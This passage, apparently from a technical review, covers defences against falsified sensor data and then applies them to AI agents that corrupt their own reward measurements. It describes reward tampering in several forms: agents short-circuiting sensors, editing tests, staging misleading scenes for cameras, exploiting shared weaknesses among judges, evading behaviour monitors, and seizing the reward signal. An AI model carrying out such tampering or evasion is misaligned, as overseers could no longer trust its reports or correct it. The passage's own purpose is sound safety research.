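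The paper's fastest method starts with a tree that covers every bus, then prunes branches that contain no critical bus, as long as the remaining meters do not depend on a pruned branch. On the 300-bus grid, it took seconds, while an exact method might take days, and it needed almost as few meters.

Operators can also install phasor measurement units, which use GPS to measure the voltage angle at a bus directly. *Smart Grid Integrity Attacks* reports that *p* + 1 secure units at well-chosen buses are enough to neutralise *p* attacks, though finding the minimum number of units is again NP-hard. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) offers fast greedy algorithms for choosing which meters to protect and where to put the secure units.

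### Trusted nodes in a network

Protection can also substitute for redundancy in networks that must reach consensus. In such a network, each computer, or node, receives values only from its neighbours, and all nodes approach a common value by repeatedly averaging what they receive. A standard defence is for each node to discard up to f neighbouring values above its own and up to f below. This works only in densely connected networks, and a tree-shaped network cannot tolerate even one adversary this way.

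*Resilient Consensus Protocol in the Presence of Trusted Nodes* (Abbas, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2014) assumes that each node can identify some trusted neighbours, which an attacker cannot compromise. A node takes the range spanned by its own value and those of its trusted neighbours, discards any value outside that range, and averages the rest. If a node holds 22, its trusted neighbour holds 20 and two adversaries report 35 and 21, the node discards the 35 and moves to 21. Adversaries can slow the node's approach to the trusted value but cannot prevent it.

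They proved that this rule guarantees consensus despite any number of adversaries if and only if the trusted nodes meet two conditions:

- Every other node has at least one trusted neighbour.
- The trusted nodes form a connected network among themselves.

If the first condition fails, adversaries may surround a node and keep it at its starting value. If the second fails, two separate groups of trusted nodes may settle on different values.

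The number of nodes that need protection depends on the shape of the network. In a star, only the central node needs it, but in a line of ten nodes, all eight inner ones do. A designer who can limit the number of attackers may need to protect fewer. In *Improving Network Connectivity and Robustness Using Trusted Nodes*, Abbas, Laszka and Koutsoukos (2017) describe a network that an attacker could split by removing two nodes. Once two well-chosen nodes were trusted, the attacker had to remove four. Finding the smallest trusted set is NP-hard, so they start with a set that meets both conditions above and drop nodes from it one at a time, as long as the network stays as well connected as required. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) also uses a greedy method for networks whose nodes estimate a state together.

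The trusted nodes also determine what the others agree on. *Resilient Dynamic Average Consensus based on Trusted agents* (Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani, 2023) considers nodes whose readings change over time. Nobody can find out the true reading of an adversary's sensor, so the average of all readings cannot be computed, and the algorithm tracks the average of the trusted nodes' readings instead. If the trusted thermometers in a warehouse all hang near the heater, the network will agree on a temperature that is too high for the warehouse as a whole.

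The guarantee covers any number of adversaries, but its bound on the error is very loose. The bound is proportional to how much the change in one node's reading can differ from the change in another's in a single step. For the line of ten nodes, the constant of proportionality exceeds 10²⁶.

Trusted nodes help only if other nodes make use of them. *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks* (2018) reports experiments in which some players tried to reach consensus while others worked against it. Revealing that certain players were honest had almost no effect on the success rate, except in games with five adversaries where players could communicate. In those games, revealing two or more honest players helped. That is one significant result among six combinations of conditions, so it may be due to chance.

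### Using verified data to choose from a list

Charikar and colleagues proposed semi-verified learning for cases where most of a data set is false and an algorithm can return only a list of candidate answers. The method chooses among them using a small amount of data verified as genuine. For example, if 12 sensors measure the same constant and nine may be corrupted, up to four candidates remain, and one protected reading identifies the right one.

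With noisy data, Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified points needed to grow only logarithmically with the list's length. For example, if each verified point rules out half of the remaining false candidates, ten points are enough for a list of 1,000. Conversely, if an algorithm can learn from k verified points, someone with none can run it on many random groups of k untrusted points. With 10% honest data and k = 3, about one group in 1,000 is entirely honest, so a few thousand groups will probably yield a list that includes a good answer.

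Verified points can only select an answer from the list, so they can't make up for an inaccurate list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced low-accuracy lists, which made the final answers less accurate too. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that the error in typical results depends on α, the honest fraction of the large data set, and does not shrink as the number of verified points grows.

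With enough verified points, it is therefore better to ignore the untrusted data. For the mean of points with d numbers each, the error of the best candidate is roughly proportional to 1/√α, where α is the fraction of the data that is honest. The error of a plain average of k verified points is proportional to √(d/k). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the verified points alone give a smaller error once k exceeds αd. With 1,000 numbers per point and 10% honest data, this takes about 100 verified points. With one number per point, a single verified point is about as good as the best candidate.

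Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, found that a much smaller honest minority can be enough if each source answers several questions. Reviewers judge items that are either good or bad, and each reviews r items chosen at random. Honest reviewers err with probability p on each item, and the rest may collude. Given the true values of a few random items, an algorithm can recover nearly all the others if the honest fraction satisfies

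α > 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ.

If each reviewer judges ten items and honest reviewers never err, the threshold is one honest reviewer in 1,024. If honest reviewers err 10% of the time, the threshold rises to about one in 357. The number of verified items depends on the accuracy required and on r, but not on the total number of items.

The proof is based on counting how often each of the 2ʳ possible sets of answers occurs for each group of r items. When α is above the threshold, the true set always accounts for more than 1/2ʳ of the reviews, so at least one other set must fall below that share, and the algorithm can exclude it. Enough exclusions leave only a few broad possibilities. For example, if the reviews show that every pair of items has matching values, then either all the items are good or all are bad, and verifying one item determines which. At or below the threshold, dishonest reviewers can make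 every set of answers equally common, and the reviews then contain no information.

The method needs roughly nʳ reviewers, where n is the number of items and r is the number each person reviews. For 100 items, that is 10²⁰ reviewers if each person reviews ten items. If each reviews two, it is about 10,000, which is feasible, but then more than a quarter of the reviewers must be honest.

Choosing which points to verify can reduce the number of checks needed for some tasks but not for others. In *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*, Black and Ye (2025) studied data in which only a small fraction λ is relevant and an expert can check any single point. They proved that estimating a simple rate to within ε always takes on the order of 1/(ε²λ) checks, or about 40,000 for an error of 0.05 when 1% of the data is relevant. Testing whether the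 relevant data is spread evenly over many categories can take far fewer checks than verifying everything, as long as unverified data is plentiful.

### Training with a small clean dataset

Similar methods protect machine learning spread across many computers. In federated learning, each client trains a shared model on its own data and sends an update to a server, which combines the updates from all clients. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) notes that the limit of one half generally applies here too.

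*FLTrust* (2020) gets around this by having the server collect a small clean dataset. The server computes its own update from that data and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction. It ignores updates that point the opposite way and scales the rest to the size of its own, so a client gains nothing by sending a huge one. In tests on six datasets, the method withstood a large fraction of malicious clients, including some that adapted their attacks to it. The models were as good as those that plain averaging produced without any attack.

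These results cover only the attacks that were tested, and others might do better. *FedGuard* (2025) warns that most defences target a single type of attack and fail when malicious clients mix several. For instance, methods that compare the direction of updates can miss false updates that closely resemble honest ones. FedGuard also relies on a small clean dataset, but uses it to test whether the clients' models show signs of biased training.

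Collecting clean data takes few resources compared with protecting hundreds of meters. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026), which uses clean data to set a reference direction for each round, suggests using samples the server already holds, data the institution owns, or samples contributed with consent and checked by hand. It is harder to ensure that the clean data resemble the honest clients' data. If a hospital network's clean dataset contains only adults, updates from a children's hospital may look like an attack.

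### Secret signals from an honest actuator

A designer can also expose false sensors by protecting an actuator. In secret excitation, also called dynamic watermarking, an honest actuator adds a small random amount to each command, and only the actuator and the reader have access to that amount. The system responds to these additions, so their effects appear in honest readings but not in a recording or simulation sent by a false sensor. This can reveal an attack even if the attacker controls every sensor, because the attacker doesn't know the random amounts.

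Suppose a heater warms a room, and the temperature above that outdoors follows

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + m(t) + w(t).

Here u(t) is the normal heating, m(t) is the secret random amount and w(t) is the effect of draughts. Both m and w are Gaussian with mean zero and known variances, and they are independent. An honest thermometer reads x(t) exactly, but the reader receives y(t), which may be false. At each step, the reader calculates the change that the normal heating does not explain:

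R(t) = y(t+1) − 0.9y(t) − u(t).

For an honest thermometer, R = m + w. The reader runs two tests over a long period:

1. The average of m × R should equal the variance of m.
2. The average of (R − m)² should equal the variance of w.

If the readings keep passing both tests, the average squared error that the attacker adds must shrink to zero. Let v be the attacker's distortion, so that R = m + w + v. The first test requires v to be uncorrelated with m, and the second allows a nonzero v only if it partly cancels w. But the attacker sees the true temperature, which reveals only the sum m + w, so a distortion that cancels w also cancels part of m and fails the first test. A false offset of 10 degrees also fails because it adds 1 degree to R at every step.

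Suppose m has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees and w has a standard deviation of 1 degree. The first average is then 0.25 for an honest thermometer and zero for one that sends a simulation. Chance typically shifts the result by about 0.19 after ten steps, which makes the two hard to tell apart, but by only about 0.06 after 100 steps, when telling them apart is easy. With constant heating, the secret signal makes the room's temperature fluctuate about 12% more. A stronger signal would expose an attack sooner but disturb the room more.

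The guarantee fails if the attacker can read or control the source of the signal. An attacker who knows m can pass both tests by simulating a false room that responds to it. The method also works less well for systems that do not settle on their own. Suppose a vehicle's engine adds secret accelerations, and an attacker has added 10 metres to all three position sensors from the start. The readings still respond to every acceleration, so the offset goes undetected.

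### Checking a random sample of cases

Some measurements are too expensive to protect in every case, such as an inspector's visit to confirm that a repaired boiler is safe. The operator can then check a random sample and penalise anyone who cheated. Suppose cheating gains 1 if it goes undetected, a check always exposes it, and the operator checks 5% of cases. With a penalty L, the average result of cheating is

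0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × L.

This is negative only if L is more than 19. In general, for a check rate q, the penalty must exceed (1 − q)/q times the gain.

| Share of cases checked | Penalty needed for a gain of 1 |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 99 |
| 5% | More than 19 |
| 10% | More than 9 |
| 20% | More than 4 |
| 50% | More than 1 |

If a check exposes only 80% of cheating, a 5% check rate has the same effect as a 4% rate with perfect checks, and the penalty must exceed 24. If the largest penalty the operator can impose is 4, the check rate must exceed 20%. The required penalty grows in proportion to the gain from cheating, so the operator should check high-stakes cases more often.

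The arithmetic applies only to someone who weighs average gains and whom the penalty would really hurt. Checks also do little to prevent a single decisive act. Someone who cheats once escapes 95% of the time, although the chance of escaping every check falls to 8% over 50 cases in a row. Fifty clean checks also don't establish that cheating is rare, since the true rate could still be about 6%.

### When the protection is not real

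Every method in this section works only if the attacker cannot reach the protected part. Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015), in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, object that most earlier work made "a very strong assumption" in treating some meters as absolutely protected. They consider it more realistic that a meter's chance of compromise depends on how much the defender spends protecting it. Even if each of 300 protected meters has only an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that none is compromised is about 5%.

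Securing a device and its communications does not stop an attacker from changing the quantity it measures. For example, an attacker can put a heater next to a tamper-proof thermometer, which will then send a false reading with a valid signature.

Misplaced trust can leave the reader worse off than having no protection. If the vehicle's P1 is compromised and reads 110 metres while P2 and P3 correctly read 100, a majority vote would return 100. A reader who trusts P1 accepts 110 and concludes that the two honest sensors are under attack. The signs of failure differ between methods, and some failures produce none:

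| Method | How it can fail | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Protected meters | The attacker reaches one of them | Honest unprotected meters appear false, or nothing if the attacker controls those too |
| Trusted nodes | The attacker takes over one of them | The nodes may agree as usual, but on a false value |
| Verified data | Someone verified false points | Newly verified points contradict the chosen answer |
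| Clean dataset | It is poisoned or unrepresentative | If unrepresentative, good results on the clean data but poor ones for some honest clients; if poisoned, possibly nothing |
| Secret signal | The attacker learns it | Nothing |
| Secret signal | The actuator stops adding it | Every sensor appears false at once |
| Random checks | The attacker can predict them | Checked cases look clean, but a surprise check of the others finds cheating |

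A basic set of meters has exactly as many readings as unknown angles, so some state always fits the readings, and a failure cannot be detected from them alone. A designer can protect more than this minimum so that the protected measurements can be checked against each other. The earlier rules then apply within the protected set, with f as the number of protected sensors that may fail. This helps only if no single stolen key or careless technician can compromise all of them.

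## Applying the bounds when the attacker is a trained agent

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent acts and receives a reward computed from measurements of the result, and training makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. The measurements may come from tests run on a program, ratings by people or other models, or a robot's sensors.

An agent trained on a measured reward can corrupt its measurements without aiming to deceive, because training reinforces any action that raises the measured reward, including actions that falsify it.

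### A model of corrupted reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) state this problem mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Their agent moves among states, which are situations such as standing in the kitchen. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward, which is all the agent receives. The two rewards are equal in an honest state, but the observed reward can be anything in a corrupted one.

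In one of their hypothetical examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In a real example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game found that it could score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy available to someone who knows which states are corrupted. Everitt and colleagues proved that if the true rewards and the corruption can take any form, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

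The proof pairs every world with a mirror world. Each true reward r becomes 1 − r in the mirror world, and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. With two states, the pair might look like this:

| State | Observed reward in both worlds | True reward | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a share p of its time in the shower, its true reward per step is p in one world and 1 − p in the other. The best policy for each world earns 1 per step, so the robot's regret is 1 − p in one and p in the other, and the larger of these is at least one half. No policy has a lower worst-case regret than moving at random between the two rooms.

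### When each state reports only on itself

The bounds for sensors work by limiting the number of corrupted sensors. Everitt and colleagues proved that a similar limit on the number of corrupted states is not enough, even if the agent can reach and stay in any state and most states have high rewards.

Suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them are corrupted. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in the state that shows 1. But that state may be worth 0.1, while the state that shows 0.1 is worth 1. The agent then loses 0.9 at every step. With 1,000 states showing evenly spaced rewards from 0.001 to 1, and still at most two corrupted, it could lose 0.999 at every step.

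Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence of the true rewards can do just as badly as one that assumes they are accurate, because it has no evidence about which states are corrupted.

The agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If a corrupted state shows a high reward, observations from uncorrupted states cannot reveal the error. The agent therefore has only one sensor for each reward, and corrupting that sensor is enough to mislead the agent.

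### One safe state or more than 2f states

Some kinds of training let the agent learn about one state while in another, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. For example, a person in the kitchen can tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless, and the short circuit cannot distort that message because it happens only in the shower.

Suppose at most f states corrupt what the agent receives while it is in them, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. It can then learn every true reward in a finite expected time if each state meets at least one of these conditions:

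- The agent can observe its reward from at least one state that is known to be safe.
- The agent can observe its reward from more than 2f states.

A report received in a safe state is always true. At most f reports are false, so with more than 2f reports the majority is right. Everitt and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, an agent that maximises expected true reward will reduce its average regret per step to zero in the long run.

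Their example has two states, each worth either 0 or 1, with at most one corrupted:

| Feedback | Received in state 1 | Received in state 2 | True rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |

With decoupled feedback, any other pair of true rewards would mean both states were corrupted. With ordinary feedback, either report could be the false one, so the agent can rule out only the case where state 1 is worth 1 and state 2 is worth 0.

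The theorem requires more than two reports for f = 1, and the agent succeeds here only because its two reports agree. If the message in state 2 had given both states a value of 1, the agent would know that one of the two states was corrupted, but not the value of state 1. Similarly, someone reading two thermometers that disagree can tell that at least one is wrong, but not what the temperature is.

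Under the theorem, either a majority of uncorrupted sources or a trusted source is enough. Similarly, an estimator can recover the state of a linear system from enough unprotected sensors or from protected ones.

Everitt and colleagues compared several kinds of training against these conditions. Careful human evaluations given in a secure laboratory can serve as the anchor. Stories that convey human values can supply the majority, since an agent may hear about the same situation in many places. An agent that watches a person act usually learns only about nearby states, which may be too few. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only if nothing is corrupted. The theorem is best suited to faulty sensors, because an evaluator who makes the same mistake everywhere would corrupt every report.

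Repeated sampling leads to a similar limit. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), a paper on learning from partly false rewards, assumes that fewer than half the samples are corrupted. It notes that if the rewards are otherwise free of noise, the median of the samples for each state and action recovers the true value. This helps against an attacker who interferes now and then, but not in the robot's shower, where every sample would be corrupted.

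### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

Decoupling, which requires neither a majority nor a safe state, can also remove the incentive to tamper. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

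Suppose the supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, and the agent tampers 20% of the time. Tampering adds 10 points either to all ratings or only to ratings of tampering.

| Training method | Effect of tampering | Average rating for working | Average rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adds 10 to every rating | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled | Adds 10 to every rating | 3 | 2 |
| Decoupled | Adds 10 only to ratings of tampering | 1 | 2 |

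In the second row, one rating in five is inflated whichever action the supervisor is rating, so both averages rise by 2 and working still has the higher one. Uesato and colleagues proved that under this condition, training changes the agent in the same direction, on average, as uncorrupted ratings would. In a simulated world where agents could move the blocks that stored their feedback, ordinary reinforcement learning led to tampering in 78% of episodes, compared with 6% for one decoupled method.

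In the last row, the guarantee fails because tampering skews the feedback in its own favour. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and concede that they violate the proof's assumption in many real settings. Training would still favour working in this example if the agent tampered less than 10% of the time, so the method may work if tampering starts out rare. The method also needs a supervisor who can accurately rate actions that nobody has carried out.

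### Choosing at random among good options

When an agent cannot cross-check its rewards, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. An ordinary agent does worst when the single most attractive state is corrupted, and a random choice will probably avoid that state.

If a share c of the states is corrupted and the agent sets the threshold at 1 − √c, its average regret is at most

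1 − (1 − √c)².

This is about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupted, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. In a simulated grid of 25 squares with one corrupted square and four good ones, quantilising agents earned an average true reward of 0.67 to 0.77 per step, depending on the threshold. A standard learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupted square and earned about 0.01.

The bound requires good states to be common and corrupted ones rare. If an agent can falsify its reward in thousands of slightly different ways, corrupted states would be common, and a random choice would often land on one. The bound also requires that the agent can stay in whichever state it picks. Everitt and colleagues give a version for agents that have to keep moving, but its guarantee can be much weaker, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

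### Which assumptions survive training

Every impossibility result in this field also applies to trained agents, because no defender can tell identical sets of readings apart, however capable the attacker is. The guarantees are less secure because they depend on assumptions that training can undermine.

| Assumption | With broken or attacked sensors | With a trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| At most f measurements are corrupted | The designer estimates f from the possible causes of failure | f depends on the agent's ability and on what training rewards |
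| The same measurements stay corrupted | Often realistic | Fails if the agent keeps gaining access |
| Corrupted measurements may collude | Worst-case bounds allow for it | Still covered, but collusion is now the normal case |
| The reader knows the commands sent to the actuators | The operator sends them | The agent chooses them, so something outside the agent must record them |
| An honest sensor shows what the reader needs to know | The designer chooses suitable sensors | Fails if the agent can arrange what the sensor sees |

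A designer can estimate how often thermometers break, but the number of measurements that an agent corrupts may change during training. An agent that can edit one of five tests this week may next week find the password to the server that stores all five. Everitt and colleagues assumed that a given state is always corrupted in the same way, and left open what happens when the agent's own actions can change how a state is corrupted.

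The problem may be worse for agents that modify the software they run on. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions inherit these changes, so damage to the measurements can accumulate. A design that tolerates two corrupted tests would then fail after three versions that each corrupted just one more test.

#### Training finds shared weaknesses

Independent reward errors do surprisingly little harm in training. Suppose each reward is a pass or a fail and is independently wrong with probability ε. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) shows that the average adjustment to the model is then 1 − 2ε times what correct rewards would produce. If 30% of the rewards are wrong, the average adjustment is still in the right direction, but at 40% of full strength. At 50%, the average adjustment is zero. Errors that push the model the same wrong way on many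 tasks do not cancel out like this.

Training also acts as a search for such errors, because an output that exploits one will score well. The easiest way to get a high reward may be to exploit a weakness that all the judges share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies a simple form of this search, in which a model writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from several judges. The paper calculates a limit on how far, on average, that score can exceed the answer's true quality. The table applies the formula to judges whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point.

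| Judges | Correlation between their errors | Limit for the best of 100 answers | Limit for the best of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 9 | 0 | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 9 | 0.4 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0.4 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |

With a correlation of 0.4, replacing nine judges with an unlimited number barely lowers the limit. These figures also assume that the judges stay equally reliable throughout the search. An agent that learns from earlier scores may start writing the kind of answers that the judges assess badly, and then the limits no longer apply.

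Comparing the judges with each other will not reveal the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove this with what is in effect the two-worlds argument. For any set of scores, some answers could be worse than assumed, with every judge overrating them by exactly the difference. The scores and the disagreements between judges would be the same, so only a measurement from outside the group can distinguish this case from the assumed one.

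In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about training itself. As developers average more reward models (models trained to predict human ratings), the result approaches that of training on the true reward plus any bias the reward models share. This result is ideal if there is no shared bias, but adding more models will not remove one that exists. The damage from a shared bias can grow exponentially as developers relax the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original.

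Test results agree with the theory. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that using a group of reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but did not end it, because all the models in the group shared some errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators, and eventually its score kept rising while it got fewer mathematics problems right.

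#### One policy controls every lie

The worst-case bounds already allow corrupted sensors to collude, so they still apply when the attacker is a trained agent. But a designer can no longer assume that the attack will be weaker than the worst case. Methods that recover the truth from a corrupted majority work only if the false readings do not match, and a single policy that generates all the false readings can make them match without any communication between the sensors.

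The agent often controls the actuators too. This does not by itself defeat the bounds, because enough uncorrupted position sensors can still determine a vehicle's position when an attacker controls the engine. But it does rule out defenses that send secret signals through the actuators, since the agent would have to add those signals to its own commands. The agent can also steer the system to places where the sensors work badly. If a camera can judge an object's distance only while the camera is moving sideways, an agent that controls the camera can keep it still.

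### Misleading scenes and honest sensors

An agent can also leave every sensor intact and change what the sensors measure. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that puts a picture in front of a camera. The camera still shows what is in front of it, so it is working in the usual sense.

Suppose five cameras check whether a robot has stocked a warehouse shelf, and the robot fills the shelf with empty boxes. None of the cameras is corrupted, their signatures are valid, and all five correctly show a shelf full of boxes, even though it holds no goods.

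This is consistent with the theorems. A shelf of full boxes and a shelf of empty ones produce the same readings on all five cameras, so the smallest number of sensors that register the difference is zero, and the system cannot detect the deception even with f = 0. Adding cameras would not help. A scale under the shelf would, but the robot could defeat it by putting bricks in the boxes.

A designer counting the measurements an agent may corrupt should therefore include every measurement whose subject the agent can alter. An agent's reach is the set of measurements it can alter, either directly or by changing what they measure. The warehouse robot has all five cameras within its reach even if it cannot touch any of them.

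The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues considers basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the camera image. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens may still believe that no diamond is there, because it needs an accurate model of the world to predict what it will see later. The approach works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly, the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done, and the agent has no incentive to alter the part of itself that forms the beliefs.

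They also point out a drawback of giving the reward its own sensors. An agent that navigates by the same camera that determines its reward has some reason to keep the view clear, and using a separate camera for the reward removes that reason.

Honest rewards may not teach the agent to leave the scene alone either, because a good outcome and a high reward normally occur together during training. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent may conclude that the reward signal itself was the goal, a conclusion they say no observation can refute. The agent would then have an incentive to take control of the signal.

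### Limiting what the agent can reach

Despite these problems, the bounds still hold whenever something outside the agent actually limits how many sensors it can alter. If five sensors measure the same quantity and the agent can alter at most two, it cannot change the majority, no matter how intelligent it is or how long it trains.

This answer is strongest for software, where the operator sets the permissions. A coding agent can write its program on one machine while the operator runs the tests on another that the agent cannot access. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave a model write access to its own tests to study cheating. The paper notes that restricting such access is generally simpler than intervening inside the model.

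But permissions cover only direct access. A program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs will pass every test without solving the problem, even if the agent has never touched the test files. An agent also has to change the world to do its work, just as the stocking robot has to put boxes on the shelf, so it can usually affect the measurements of that work in some way.

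The limit also has to hold against abilities the agent gains after the limit is set. Anyone who relies on it needs evidence about which sensors the agent can corrupt. That evidence has to come from outside the sensor readings, such as from an audit of the agent's access, and has to be renewed as the agent improves.

### Making tampering harder than the task

Another answer does not assume a fixed f. The agent might be able to corrupt every sensor, but training will tend to favour doing the task if corrupting them all takes more effort.

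Suppose a task takes an agent ten hours, and falsifying any one of 20 sensors takes one hour. If all 20 sensors have to show success, tampering takes 20 hours, twice as long as doing the task honestly. If a majority is enough, tampering takes 11 hours, only one hour longer than honest work. Adding sensors helps here even when the agent can falsify all of them, which the worst-case bounds do not capture.

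The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep advanced AI systems under human control, gives the best argument for this approach in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* Designers could install many redundant sensors and have teams study every way of defeating them, with help from other AI systems. It would be enough to reject any set of recorded actions and readings that might be the result of tampering. Many alarming plans for tampering also involve building a separate system to carry it out, and overseers could watch for that step.

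The calculation changes if the sensors share a weakness. If all 20 send their readings to one database that takes three hours to break into, an attacker can tamper with every reading in three hours. ARC's first worry is about a shared weakness. If the agent's training data defines a sensor reading as whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, anyone who controls the data centre controls every reading, however well protected the sensors are.

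The time each option takes also depends on the agent's ability. If a more capable agent can falsify each sensor in 24 minutes, falsifying all 20 takes eight hours, less than the ten hours needed to do the task honestly. If the agent can't do the task, tampering is the only way to earn the reward, however long it takes.

ARC also worries about relying on a balance of power, where the most capable systems are in effect trying to tamper and only the strength of the defences stops them. ARC considers such a world unstable because a mistaken assumption or an outside shock could tip the balance.

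### Finding out what the model knows

ARC starts from the possibility that an agent will eventually be able to tamper with any fixed set of sensors. Developers may strengthen the sensors each time they find a form of tampering, and each repair may work, but the only forms left are those the new sensors miss. ARC warns that systems improved this way could work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

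The overseer therefore needs information that the readings do not contain. An agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions must predict what the sensors will show, and ARC hopes to use how it arrives at that prediction. The predicted readings normally agree because they all reflect the same real events, but after tampering they agree because someone faked them to look convincing. If these two mechanisms look different inside the model, an overseer could tell them apart even when the sensor readings are identical.

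The two-worlds argument does not rule this out, because it applies only to procedures that use the readings alone. If the computations inside the model differ between the two worlds, the overseer has evidence besides the readings. In the warehouse, the robot's prediction that the cameras will show a full shelf might depend on an internal representation of the boxes as empty.

The main objection is that nobody knows whether such differences can always be found. ARC illustrates the danger with a test for prime numbers. A number N passes the test for a smaller number a if aᴺ and a leave the same remainder when divided by N. Every prime passes for every a, and almost every other number fails after a few values of a are tried. But 561 (3 × 11 × 17) also passes for every a. A model that had learned only this test could not distinguish 561 from a prime, although the two pass for different reasons.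 Similarly, a model might predict that the sensors will show success without representing whether the success is real.

Better tests for primes exist, and ARC knows of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms are impossible to tell apart efficiently. Even so, the author guesses only about a 20% chance that a general principle of this kind is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering.

A detector that reads the model's internal activity could also become another measurement the agent can corrupt. If developers use its output as part of the reward, training will favour tampering that the detector misses. Uesato and colleagues saw this happen with a detector that monitored behaviour. Their agent learned to evade it by moving the blocks a little at a time.

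If the mechanisms turn out to be indistinguishable, ARC suggests making the sensors strong enough that nobody could defeat them by accident. Tampering would then require actions chosen for that purpose, and the overseer could look for signs of it in the part of the system that proposes actions. ARC considers this the harder step, because a system that can predict success without distinguishing real success from false might also be able to plan for success without distinguishing them.

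## Evidence from models that could reach their own measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reported the first experiments on ARC's idea that a model's internal activity could reveal tampering that doesn't show in the measurements. The experiments are now dated, and their language models had at most 7 billion parameters. They are still useful because the researchers knew the truth in every case, so they could count the false passes that voting would accept.

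### A diamond in a vault

The main task uses short Python programs. Each begins with a list, the vault, that contains a diamond. One piece of code, the protector, acts on the vault, and then another, the robber, does the same. The diamond is safe if it is still in the list at the end. Three measurements check for it. In one tampered example the robber takes the diamond, but all three still pass:

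| Measurement | Why it passes without a diamond |
|---|---|
| The greatest shine in the vault is 5 | The protector replaced the shine function with one that always returns 5 |
| The greatest hardness in the vault is 5 | The protector added a rock as hard as a diamond |
| The vault's printed description includes "Diamond" | The protector rewrote the description |

The hardness sensor is working correctly, since the rock really is that hard. Like the cameras that showed a shelf of full boxes, it gives an accurate reading of a misleading scene.

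The training set has 5,000 trusted cases, built only from simple actions that cannot fool the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones:

| Untrusted cases | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, all three measurements pass | 40% | 8,000 |
| Diamond gone, all three pass (false passes) | 10% | 2,000 |
| All three fail | 35% | 7,000 |
| The measurements disagree | 15% | 3,000 |

Voting cannot catch the false passes because every sensor is corrupted (f = n) and the readings exactly match those from an untampered vault. Even unanimity, the strictest rule, accepts all 2,000 false passes along with the 8,000 real ones, so one in five accepted cases is wrong.

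A detector therefore needs other evidence. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the three measurements from the program's text, hoping this would require it to track the diamond. In most of their methods, they then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. None of the methods used the true answers for the untrusted cases. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a random real pass above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

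| Method | What it learns from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for evidence of tampering | Cases with conflicting measurements, compared with trusted cases | 0.93 |
| "Dirtiness" probe | Untrusted passes, compared with trusted passes | 0.91 |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | The combined result of the measurements, except in untrusted cases where all three passed | 0.89 |

The researchers set a performance ceiling by training a probe on the true answers, which a real overseer would not have. They report in one place that no method came close to this ceiling, but in another that four did.

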